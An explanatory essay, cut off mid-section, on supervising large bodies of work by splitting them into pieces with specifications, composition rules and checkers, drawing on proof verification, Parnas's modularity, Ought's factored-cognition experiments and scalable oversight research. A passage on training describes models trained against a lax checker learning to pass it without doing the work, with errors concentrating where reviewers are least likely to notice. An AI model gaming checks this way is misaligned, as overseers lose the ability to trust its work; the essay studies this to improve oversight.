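# Supervising Large Amounts of Work by Dividing It into Independently Checkable Pieces

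## What it means to check work in pieces

Checking work in pieces means dividing a large body of work into parts, comparing each part with a written statement of what it must do, and relying on a general reason why correct parts make a correct whole. Table-makers used this method in the eighteenth century, and journal editors use it when they send different parts of a long proof to different referees. It becomes necessary when a group produces more work than the person responsible for the result can read.

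Mathematicians have met this limit more than once. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the tightest way to pack equal spheres. A dozen referees worked on it for years and then gave up, according to *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017). They thought the proof seemed to work, but they lacked the time and energy to verify all of it. Hales and a team then rewrote the argument in formal logic that a computer program could check. The amount to check has since grown. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check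 new results* describes as too much for any human to digest.

### A calculation by fifty workers

Suppose a company wants to know what it owes on 5,000 invoices, each listing a quantity and a unit price. Fifty clerks each take a hundred invoices, multiply quantity by price on every one, and hand in a subtotal. One of them then adds the fifty subtotals. The finance director has an hour to decide whether to accept the total.

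She is the *supervisor*, the person or body that must decide whether to accept the whole work. The clerks are *workers*, as an AI system doing the same job would be. Each batch of a hundred invoices with its subtotal is a *piece*, a part of the work produced and checked as a unit. The final addition is the fifty-first piece. A *checker* accepts or rejects a piece. Here the checker is a second clerk, but it could be a program.

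Every piece needs a *specification*, a statement of what it must do. The specification for the seventh batch might be "Given invoices 601 to 700, produce the sum, in cents, of quantity times unit price." The clerk who adds the subtotals relies on part of this specification. He may assume that the seventh subtotal is in cents and covers each of those invoices once, without knowing how his colleague calculated it. The *interface* between two pieces is what someone working on one may assume about the other without looking inside it.

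A *local check* uses only the piece, its specification and the specifications of the pieces it relies on. The second clerk needs a hundred invoices and a one-sentence specification to check the seventh batch. To check the final addition, he needs the fifty subtotals, which he assumes are correct.

A *dependency graph* is a diagram of which pieces rely on which others. This one is simple, with fifty batches that rely on nothing and one addition that relies on all of them. (Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a machine-checked proof whose graph links 29,500 intermediate theorems.) If each clerk had instead carried on from the previous clerk's running total, the graph would be a chain, and a mistake in the third batch would make every later total wrong. Local checks on the later batches would still pass, since each would start from the incoming total without verifying it.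 A local check shows only that a piece is right if the pieces it relies on are right.

Finally, the director needs a *composition rule*, the reason why correct pieces make a correct whole. For the invoices, the rule is that numbers can be added in any order or grouping without changing the total, provided that the batches contain every invoice exactly once. So she reads the fifty-one specifications, confirms that the ranges run from 1 to 5,000 without gaps or overlaps, sees that a checker has passed every piece, and accepts the total without adding anything herself.

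The French engineer Gaspard de Prony ran an office much like this one in the 1790s, when the government wanted new logarithmic and trigonometric tables so large that he could not hope to finish them in his lifetime. He took the idea from Adam Smith's account of pin-making, as he explains in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators worked out the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty others, who needed to know only how to add and subtract, filled in the ninety-nine lines below. The office did every calculation twice and prepared its checks in advance. In less than two years it produced about 2.3 million numbers, of which at most one in a hundred came directly from a formula. De Prony noticed that the workers with the least education produced the sheets with the fewest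 errors. A worker can evidently get a piece right without understanding the whole, but the mathematicians had to understand why correct sheets would make a correct table.

### The central condition and three ways to miss it

Write $S_1, \dots, S_n$ for the specifications of the pieces and $G$ for the goal. If piece $i$ meets $S_i$ for every $i$, and if

$$S_1 \wedge S_2 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n \Rightarrow G,$$

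then the whole meets $G$. This is elementary logic, and it holds for fifty pieces or fifty million. The difficulty lies in knowing that the two premises are true, and that $G$ is what the supervisor wanted.

Checking work in pieces can verify the whole only if every piece is checked. When Andrew Wiles submitted his 200-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, the journal's editor divided the manuscript among six reviewers. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* recounts how one of them, Nick Katz, spent two months on his portion with a colleague, Luc Illusie, and emailed Wiles whenever they could not follow a step. One of his answers did not satisfy them, and the problem turned out to be a gap that threatened the whole argument, however sound the other five portions were.

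The whole can be wrong in three ways even when every local check passes. First, a checker may accept a piece that does not meet its specification. The second clerk may misread the same smudged figure as the first. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed calculating engines, wrote that a friend had corrected more than five hundred errors in astronomical tables published by order of the French Board of Longitude. Babbage thought such errors especially dangerous because people who calculate independently from the same tables "will agree in the same errors". Programs that check proofs can also go wrong. Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, has had bugs, as Hindustan Times reports, and its users guard against them by running versions of the checker written in several programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

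In the second case, a specification is wrong because it does not express what people meant. Suppose the company's suppliers give discounts, and the director forgot them when she wrote down the goal. Every batch meets its specification and the specifications imply the goal as written, but the company overpays. More checking of the batches will not reveal the mistake, because it is in the goal. Somebody has to compare the written goal with the intention behind it. According to a Russian-language report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library did this as a separate job for the Riemann proof and confirmed that the formal statement matches the accepted definition. Better checking does not remove the need for this work, because people must still say what a correct output would be. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how much human effort AI-assisted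 work requires. In its model, the effort of specification grows with the size and novelty of the task and remains even when checking is perfect.

The third possibility is that the specifications do not imply the goal. Suppose the director had assigned invoices 1 to 100, then 100 to 200, then 200 to 300, and so on up to 5,000. Each clerk would do exactly what his sheet required, each check would pass, and the total would count forty-nine invoices twice. The director could find the error only by reading the specifications together. The same kind of failure would occur if the specification of a single batch left out the discounts while the goal included them.

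That reading takes minutes with invoices, but in other work the composition rule may be weak or missing. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, lists independence and composability among the properties of a good division, meaning that people can do the subtasks separately and the answers combine into an answer to the original question. Its main example is summarising a book by summarising each chapter. But an accurate summary of chapter two of a detective novel may well leave out the unlocked window that matters in chapter twenty, and then the chapter summaries can't explain the ending, even if they are all accurate. Evidence can be hard to combine too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety assessment of an AI system could be badly wrong even if no single study behind it is, because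 the studies share assumptions and whoever combines them may treat their uncertainties as independent.

### When checking is easier than producing

Even when work is divided into pieces, how easy it is to check depends on the kind of work. A sudoku may take an hour to solve by trial and error, but checking the solution takes only twenty-seven short inspections, one for each row, column and box, plus a glance to confirm that the printed digits are unchanged. Factorisation is similar. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying the primes in order takes twenty-four attempts, while checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. With very large numbers, the difference is so great that internet security depends on it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that verifying a solution takes a split second while finding one is practically impossible.

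These are favourable cases. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* also describes cases in which the advantage shrinks or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The invoice batches are like the 900-digit sum, because the second clerk does the work again. Dividing the job saved the company no labour, but it let many people check at the same time and left the director with something short enough to read.

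Preparation can make work easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a program. Babbage's example was a page of figures. In a table of squares (1, 4, 9, 16, 25), the gaps are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the last. A worker who knows the first square (1), the first gap (3) and the amount by which the gap grows (2) can therefore produce the whole table by addition: 1 + 3 gives 4, the gap grows to 5, and 4 + 5 gives 9. Because each line builds on the one above, an error in addition carries into the lines below. If someone has calculated in advance that the hundredth line must be 10,000, a single comparison tests the page. Babbage, who had his engine in mind, concluded that if the last number agrees, the whole page must be correct. That is slightly too strong for human clerks, who can make two errors that cancel out or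 miscopy a line after adding it correctly.

How hard a piece is to check also depends on what the worker hands over. If a worker multiplies two large primes and claims that the product has exactly two prime factors, nobody knows a quick way to test that claim from the product alone, but a supervisor who is also given the factors can test it quickly. Supervisors can require such evidence and send back any piece without it. This works less well for claims that something is absent. A worker can prove that a program has a bug by supplying a reproducible crash, but a week without crashes does not prove that the program has no bugs.

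Some tasks can't be reliably checked in any of these ways, such as judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing. It can take years to find out whether a proposal written in an afternoon was a good one. Experts may also agree with one another and be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the luminiferous aether, the medium in which they supposed light to travel. Bowkis and colleagues use the aether as an example of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They put steering a body of research in the same class. A supervisor can split the question into parts and check some of them, such as whether the budget is plausible or whether anyone has already tried the method, but nobody has a composition rule for turning those answers into a judgement that the research is worth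 five years of work.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers call the general problem of supervising work that one could not produce or fully assess oneself *scalable oversight*. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight in training AI systems, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

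Work can be hard to supervise because it takes too much skill to understand or because there is too much of it, and the second problem may well come first. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before that output exceeds what experts can understand. They find that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects already comment less per line of code. Volume can be a problem even when each item is simple. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of a group statement that an AI system has written from 1,000 people's opinions. Anyone can understand a single opinion, but it is hard to tell whether the statement reflects all of them or includes some that nobody held. As remedies, the paper suggests giving the person judging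 the statement AI assistance and dividing the task into smaller ones. Iterated amplification, a training method proposed in 2018, also breaks hard evaluations into subproblems that humans can supervise.

Bodkin and colleagues would object to a supervisor who relied on local checks alone, because they consider it meaningless to approve AI-written output without understanding it. They want auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, without AI assistance, on how it works. This seems right for a great deal of work, but it is less convincing where the goal is stated exactly and the composition rule is sound. The finance director understands none of the batches but has good grounds for accepting the total, provided she understands the specifications and the composition rule. In AI research and most software, these are seldom so complete, and people have to understand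 whatever they leave out.

### Accepting work and training on it

Supervisors use local checks to decide whether to accept finished work, as the finance director did, and to train AI models. In training, the model attempts a piece, the checker passes or fails it, and the training process adjusts the model to make passing attempts more likely. Small pieces help with training because they are easier to judge reliably than large ones, and because a verdict on each step of a long answer locates the fault more precisely than a single verdict at the end. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that, in mathematical reasoning, supervising the intermediate steps can work better than supervising only the outcome. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the results favour this method when the steps have local answers that someone can verify, and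 that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such answers.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His conditions include that everyone agrees on what a good solution is and that a checker can judge one within seconds. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly says that a model can in effect practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. The law is plausible as a rough tendency but untested as a law, and Wei generalises mainly from benchmarks that AI systems have already solved.

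The same check can be good enough for one use but not for the other. Suppose the invoice checker has the correct subtotals but compares only the last two digits. If the clerks' mistakes are spread evenly over those digits, about one wrong subtotal in a hundred gets through, which a company might tolerate. But if the clerks earn a bonus for every accepted sheet and can try as often as they like, many of the accepted sheets may soon be wrong, because getting two digits right is less work than getting seven right. Training puts this kind of pressure on a model, whether or not the model intends anything. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI developers train systems to win human approval, the remaining mistakes concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. So a supervisor who has measured a checker's error rate on ordinary work cannot assume that rate will hold for a model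 trained against that checker.

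## Dividing the work and stating what each piece must do

Before anyone starts work, the supervisor has to state the goal, propose a division, write a specification for each piece, and show that the specifications together imply the goal. A gap found during this last step can be fixed by rewriting a sentence, while one found later may require redoing several pieces. The step is easy to skip because the pieces don't exist yet and there seems to be nothing to check.

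Suppose a company with offices in London and Stockholm wants a program that prints all its customers in one alphabetical list. The supervisor proposes two routines. Each office runs a sorting routine to put its own list of names in order. A merging routine then combines the two sorted lists. It compares the names at the top of each, moves the earlier one to the output, and repeats until both lists are empty. Two programmers can write these routines without speaking to each other if the specifications contain enough information.

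The specification of a routine usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what must be true before the routine starts, and whoever uses the routine is responsible for ensuring it. The *postcondition* is what the routine must make true by the time it finishes, if the precondition held. For merging, the precondition is that both lists are in order. If someone merges the lists "Baker, Adams" and "Clark", the output will be "Baker, Adams, Clark", and the routine's programmer is not at fault.

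The supervisor might at first specify a sorting routine only as "the output is in order". A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list contains no two names in the wrong order. So does a routine that returns "Adams, Baker" every time. A checker who compares either routine with its specification would have to approve it.

The supervisor can discover the mistake without seeing any code, by trying to derive the goal. Call the two offices' lists $L$ and $S$, the sorted versions $L'$ and $S'$, and the merged list $M$. The goal is that $M$ is in order and contains every customer. The first half follows: sorting guarantees that $L'$ and $S'$ are in order, which is what merging needs, and merging guarantees that $M$ is in order. The second half does not follow, because nothing in the specifications connects $L'$ with $L$. Adding "and the output is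 a rearrangement of the input" repairs this. Write $x \sim y$ to mean that every name occurs exactly as often in $x$ as in $y$, and $L + S$ for the two lists placed end to end. If merging has a matching postcondition, then

$$L' \sim L, \quad S' \sim S, \quad M \sim L' + S' \;\Rightarrow\; M \sim L + S.$$

The wording needs care. "The output contains the same names as the input" would allow the routine to merge two customers called Smith into one. A precondition can also require too much. If the sorting routine's precondition were "the input is already in order", a routine that did nothing would be correct, and the offices would have to do all the sorting.

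All this happens before either programmer writes any code. Mathematicians who formalise a long proof do something similar. They write a proof sketch, and a program confirms that the theorem follows from lemmas that nobody has proved yet.

### Stages, cases, claims and modules

People most often divide a job by stage, because they already think of it as a series of steps. De Prony divided his tables this way. The advantage is that each worker needs only one skill. For the composition rule, the supervisor has to show that each stage guarantees at least what the next stage assumes. The drawback is that later stages wait for earlier ones and inherit their mistakes.

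Splitting the invoices into fifty batches divides the work by case. The workers can all start at once, and the supervisor only has to show that the cases cover everything and, if someone will add up the results, that they don't overlap. A proof that treats even and odd numbers separately is also divided by case. This kind of division helps when there is a lot of work, but it does little when one case contains nearly all the difficulty.

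When the product is a judgement, such as whether a film review is favourable, it is natural to divide the work by claim. Someone writes down subclaims that would support the conclusion, then the evidence for each. Different people can check different subclaims, and a reader can see which one an objection affects. But somebody has to judge whether the subclaims together are enough to support the conclusion, and that can be as hard as answering the original question.

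A division by module gives each part a continuing responsibility, such as storing the customer records, that other parts can call on at any time. It takes more thought at the start than a list of steps, but it is worth the effort when the work will change. Large projects mix all of these divisions. The customer program divides by stage (sort, then merge) and by case (London and Stockholm).

### Parnas's rule

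The classic argument for modules over stages is David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compares two ways of dividing a small program that indexes lines of text. The program produces every rotation of each line, so "Theory of numbers" also yields "of numbers Theory" and "numbers Theory of". It then prints all the rotations in alphabetical order, so that a reader can find a line under any of its words.

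In the conventional division, each processing step had its own module. One read the lines, the next rotated them, a third alphabetised the rotations and a fourth printed them, while a fifth controlled the sequence. The later modules worked directly on tables that earlier ones had left in memory, with characters packed four to a machine word. In Parnas's alternative, one module stored the lines and supplied characters on request, such as the third character of the second word of line seven. Only that module contained information about how the lines were stored. The rotation module supplied characters of the rotated lines in the same way, and the alphabetising module could report which rotation came first, second or hundredth.

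Parnas then listed decisions that the designers might later reverse, and worked out which modules they would have to rewrite.

| Decision that changes | Division by stage | Division by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the rotations instead of writing them out | Rotation, alphabetising, output | Rotation |
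| Alphabetising everything before printing starts | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

He concluded from the comparison that designers should first list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then put each in its own part so that no other part depends on how it turns out. He thought it was almost always wrong to begin from a flowchart.

Parnas wanted programs that were quicker to write and easier to change and understand, but the rule also makes it possible to check each module separately. Under the division by stage, someone checking the output module must understand the tables it reads, and some features of those tables make sense only to a person who knows how the other modules work. Parnas judged that such a system would be comprehensible only as a whole, so nobody can check one part alone. When the interface consists of a few functions with stated results, the checker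 needs to read only those statements and the module. If the storage method changes later, the check remains valid as long as the functions give the same results.

His evidence was modest. A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, the alternative had succeeded in undergraduate class projects, and he called his verdict on comprehensibility subjective. Both divisions worked, and he noted that they could produce the same finished program. The modular version could also run slowly, because control often passes from one module to another. He also identified a design error in his own specification. He had fixed the order in which the rotation module listed its rotations, although no other module needed a particular order, and this ruled out a good design that produced the rotations in alphabetical order from the start.

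### When each part assumes the other

The merging routine relies on its input lists being in order, which the sorting routine guarantees. In what computer scientists call *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a checker shows that one part is correct on an assumption that another part guarantees. This is safe here because the sorting routine needs nothing from the merging routine. Often, though, two parts depend on each other, and checking each on the assumption that the other is correct can give false results.

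Write $\langle P\rangle X \langle Q\rangle$ for "in any system where $P$ holds, part $X$ guarantees $Q$", and $X_1 \parallel X_2$ for the two parts running together. The tempting rule is

$$\frac{\langle P_2\rangle\, X_1\, \langle P_1\rangle \qquad \langle P_1\rangle\, X_2\, \langle P_2\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; X_1 \parallel X_2\; \langle P_1 \wedge P_2\rangle}$$

The premises above the line are that each part meets its guarantee if the other does, and the conclusion below it is that both guarantees hold unconditionally. Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, gives a counterexample with two programs. The variables $x$ and $y$ both start at 0. Program $X_1$ waits until $y$ is 1 and then sets $x$ to 1. Program $X_2$ waits until $x$ is 1 and then sets $y$ to 1. Both local checks pass, because $x$ eventually becomes 1 if $y$ does,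 and $y$ eventually becomes 1 if $x$ does. But when the programs run together, each waits for the other, so neither variable ever becomes 1.

The same thing can happen without computers. An accountant signs off the books assuming that the bank has verified the cash balance, while the bank confirms the balance because the accountant has signed the books. Nobody has counted the money, even though each followed a reasonable procedure.

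One repair is for the supervisor to find an intermediate property that $X_1$ can guarantee without relying on $X_2$, and to have $X_2$ rely only on that property, so that the dependence runs one way. Rushby points out that this isn't always possible, because some systems really are circular. In his example, the Time-Triggered Architecture, computers rely on a shared record of group membership to keep their clocks synchronised, and rely on synchronised clocks to keep that record. The circularity disappears when the description includes time, because synchronisation in round ten depends on membership in round nine, which depends on synchronisation in round eight, and so on back to the start.

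Kenneth McMillan had turned this idea into a rule, and Rushby used a proof assistant called PVS to verify that the rule is sound. The rule requires a proof that each part meets its guarantee at any given moment if the other part has met its own guarantee at every earlier moment. Nothing comes before the first moment, so each part must meet its guarantee unaided then, which the two waiting programs fail to do. However, the rule cannot verify some correct systems.

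In *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues say that hardware designs of realistic size often need assume-guarantee reasoning, and they warn users of commercial checking tools to watch for circular properties.

### How small to make the pieces

A small piece is easier to check than a large one, but every division adds an interface between pieces. If the company made each of its 5,000 invoices a separate piece, a checker could verify each one in seconds. But the final addition would then have 5,000 entries instead of fifty, and any of them could be skipped or entered twice. Mistakes that used to happen inside the batches would now happen between pieces, where checking individual invoices can't reveal them.

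Dividing work more finely also magnifies the effect of checkers' mistakes. Suppose the supervisor accepts the whole only if every piece passes, and each sound piece passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. A sound whole made of $k$ pieces then passes with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$, that is about 66% for four pieces and 12% for twenty. The supervisor can lower the standard, which lets more bad pieces through, or assign several checkers to every piece, which takes more labour. A finer division is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the reliability of each check enough to offset the larger number of checks, and if explaining a piece takes no longer than doing it.

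### Ought's experiments

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, ran experiments from 2018 on how finely people can divide thinking. It called the approach *factored cognition* and described it as breaking a hard question into small pieces of work that need almost no context, so that people who don't know the larger purpose can supervise them (Ought, 2018).

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which volunteers took turns working on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that have to be solved with a computer program. It ran from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes, and then a new player, who had seen none of the work, took over the code and a shared document of notes. The organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The 103 programmers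 who took part started forty problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four.

The organisers did not rigorously compare relay with solo work, and they spread the players so thinly that only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people. They concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. On one problem, 41 players took turns, and a one-line bug remained at the end because the program had grown too complicated for anyone to find it in ten minutes. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending a whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task. One problem, for example, needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

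The relay divided the work poorly in one respect, because it ended each piece whenever time ran out. A piece that ends in the middle of a thought has no specification unless the worker stops to write one. Some players learned to do this, labelling their notes so that successors would know what to skip and spending whole turns tidying up and listing next steps.

In 2019 Ought stopped dividing the task and began dividing the evaluation of finished answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that evaluating is often easier than producing and that dividing any interesting task had required enormous numbers of pieces. In the new design, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honestly and the other to mislead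 the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and for each question a new judge chose between two competing answers under the same reading limit. Nobody could misquote the review. This design also became unmanageable. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought said that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

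The following year, Ought (2020) tried a smaller division, by claim and with a fixed number of steps. Experts read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims. Each judge saw only one step. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations, and others judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Under the composition rule, a claim counted as true only if every step looked sound.

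The researchers analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, and the settings that best suited the data, the method accepted ten true claims and only one false one. Accepting so few false claims is encouraging, but the researchers chose the settings after seeing the results. At another plausible setting, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones, which is little better than chance. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so the outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined their answers.

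Two kinds of claim were hard to judge from short quotations. In the first, the evidence was spread throughout the review. A critic may show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without ever using the word, and no short quotation conveys that. In the second, quotations could mislead without their context. The expert could support a false claim that a film was about high-school activists by quoting phrases about "kids" and "brats". The context showed that these were immature adults, but it was hard to fit enough of it into a short quotation.

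The other kind depended on noticing that something was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, its reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but none of them established that the political statement was what pleased the reviewer, who was in fact pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert had no way to point it out, because a quotation can't show that evidence is absent. Overlooked gaps like this contributed to eight of the nine cases in which the method accepted a false claim.

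In the customer program, algebra can determine whether the specifications imply the goal, but in the film example a person with little context had to judge this by impression. Ought expected better results from more steps, each simpler, as well as from better instructions and objections in the expert's own words. It had not tested these changes, and its judges worked on arguments of only a few steps, so the experiments don't show that finer division must fail on such material. But they suggest that cutting a text into quotations removes some of the evidence a judge needs.

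### Fixed workflows for crowds

Companies and researchers who hire strangers online, a practice called *crowdsourcing*, ran into similar difficulties earlier. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) cites findings that about 30% of these workers' output is low quality and that small changes in instructions affect what they produce. The usual remedy is a workflow that splits the job into tiny tasks in a fixed sequence, and the paper adapts this method to chains of language model calls.

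Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) examined how fixed workflows affect complex work. *Crowdsourcing Team Formation With Worker-Centered Modeling* summarises their finding that structures imposed from above stifle initiative and keep workers from adapting their approach to the task, which is especially harmful when the task is open-ended. Student notes on the research, 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, add that workers thought more about their own step than about the product, and that the workflow kept them from switching to a better plan even when they had found one. Teams whose members had roles and could talk to one another adapted more easily.

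An earlier paper with the same first author, however, supports planning the steps in advance. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into sequences of linked tasks with planned handoffs, and these teams needed half the work time of teams that managed themselves. The two results are compatible. A supervisor who knows the steps in advance can save a great deal of time by fixing them. If the workers will only discover the right steps by doing the work, the first division is a guess, and someone needs the authority to change it.

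### Signs of a bad division

A supervisor can often recognise a bad division before the pieces are finished, commonly because workers keep asking for context. If several of them ask the same thing, the specification is probably missing a sentence. If one worker's questions always concern the same neighbouring piece, the two pieces probably belong together. Workers who can't ask have to reconstruct the context themselves, as the relay players did with their ten-page documents.

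Specifications may also grow until they are as long as the work. The sorting routine's postcondition takes one sentence, however long the code is. A specification that runs to pages has often begun to describe how to do the piece instead of what the piece must achieve, and checking it then takes as much effort as checking the piece. The cause may be a bad boundary between pieces or the writer's distrust of the worker. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) asked 16 professionals to write specifications for a human colleague and for an AI system. The professionals gave the colleague a general intention and room to explore, but they wrote rigid, exhaustive instructions for the AI because they doubted that it could infer what they meant or set priorities. A supervisor with very long specifications should therefore find out which cause applies.

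The last sign to appear, and the one that takes the most work to fix, is that every piece passes but the pieces cannot be joined. In the customer program, both offices' lists must be in alphabetical order. Swedish puts Å after Z, while English readers expect it with A. Suppose the sorting routine follows the language settings of the computer it runs on. Stockholm's list is Berg, Lind, Åkesson, and London's is Clark, Young. Each list is in order by local rules, so each passes. A merging routine that follows the English order then produces Berg, Clark, Lind, Åkesson, Young, which is wrong in both languages. Checking either list again won't help, because the requirement "alphabetical" didn't specify which order to use, and the sorting and merging routines each settled that separately. The fix is a single module that decides which of two names comes first, for both routines to use. Parnas included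 alphabetical orderings in his 1972 list of things that a module should hide.

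## Choosing who checks each piece and how often

Once every piece has a specification, the supervisor has to decide who or what will check the piece against it, and how many times. For example, a wholesaler that wants to sell 10,000 medicines in Brazil might have their labels translated from English into Portuguese. Each label is a piece, and its specification requires the same doses and warnings as the original, in words a patient will understand. The supervisor doesn't read Portuguese and can pay for only a few hundred hours of expert time.

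### Matching checkers to pieces

Different checkers suit different parts of this specification. A short program can check that every number and unit in the original also appears in the translation. It costs almost nothing to run and will catch a change from 5 mg to 50 mg as reliably on the last label as on the first. But it will pass a label on which "do not take with alcohol" has lost its "not". A language model can cheaply compare the meanings of all 10,000 labels and would probably catch the missing "not", although it may misread the same phrases as the model that translated them.

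A lay person who speaks Portuguese can tell whether a sentence is clear but can't judge the pharmacology. The supervisor can also test a label by giving it to a lay reader and asking how many tablets to take in a day. The test covers only the questions asked, so a reader who gets the dose right may still have missed the warning about alcohol. A pharmacist who reads both languages can check everything, but checking every label would take 1,667 hours at ten minutes each.

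It makes sense to give each requirement to the cheapest checker that is reliable for it, and to run the cheap checks first, so that the pharmacist never sees a label that a program would have rejected. The pharmacist can then spend time on difficult cases, such as an abbreviation that means different things in the two countries. The supervisor can divide the checking this way only because the specification lists separate requirements. If it required only that the translation be good, the pharmacist would have to check every label.

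### What an imperfect checker leaves behind

Suppose that 200 of the labels are faulty and that a model checks all 10,000. It catches 90% of the faulty labels and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Accepted | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The checker is useful even though only 27% of the labels it flags are faulty. The pharmacist can read the 670 flagged labels in 112 hours, and 0.2% of the accepted labels are faulty, compared with 2% at the start.

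Most of the flags are false because good labels far outnumber faulty ones. If the translators improve until only 20 labels are faulty, the same checker will catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 499 good ones, so about one flag in 29 will be real. A pharmacist who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to skim.

To reduce the 20 missed faults, the supervisor could run a second checker over the accepted labels. If it also catches 90% of faults, and its misses are unrelated to the first checker's, two faults will remain, but it will also wrongly flag about 466 more labels. If both checkers miss faults for the same reason, such as a shared misunderstanding of one abbreviation, all 20 may remain. The supervisor can't predict which will happen from the 90% catch rates alone.

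### Checking a sample

With too little money to check every label, the supervisor might have the pharmacist read a random sample. If 1% of the labels are faulty, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen labels are all good is about $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so 299 checks, or about 50 hours of work, give a 95% chance of meeting at least one faulty label. The same number would do for a million labels.

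If all 299 sampled labels are good, the supervisor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are faulty. But 1% of 10,000 is 100 labels. If only one label is faulty, the chance that the sample includes it is 299 in 10,000, or about 3%. The pharmacist would have to read 9,500 labels to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Sampling therefore measures average quality. That may be enough when errors are small and their effects add up, as with invoices, but not when one error can invalidate the whole result. In a proof of 10,000 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is only 37%, yet a sample of 299 steps would almost always contain no errors. Every step of such work needs checking, which usually means finding a checker that takes less time or money per step.

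A purely random sample also ignores the fact that some faults do more harm than others. Let $q$ be the chance that a piece is faulty, $d$ the chance that the checker will catch the fault, $L$ the loss if it gets through, and $c$ the cost of the check. Checking the piece is worthwhile if

$$q \times d \times L > c.$$

Say a label costs $20 to check, 2% of labels are faulty and the pharmacist catches 90% of faults. If a mistake on a children's painkiller would cost $100,000, the check saves $1,800 on average. If a mistake on a hand cream would cost $500, the check saves $9 and isn't worth making. By the same reasoning, a piece that many others rely on deserves more checking. But $q$ and $L$ are usually guesses, so the supervisor should keep part of the budget for random checks, which can reveal unexpected faults. Random checks also give workers more reason to take care over the hand creams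 than if they knew nobody would check them.

### Voting until one answer leads

If one check isn't reliable enough, the supervisor can repeat it and take a vote. Collecting a fixed number of votes wastes effort on easy pieces, so it's better to keep collecting answers until one leads by $k$ votes.

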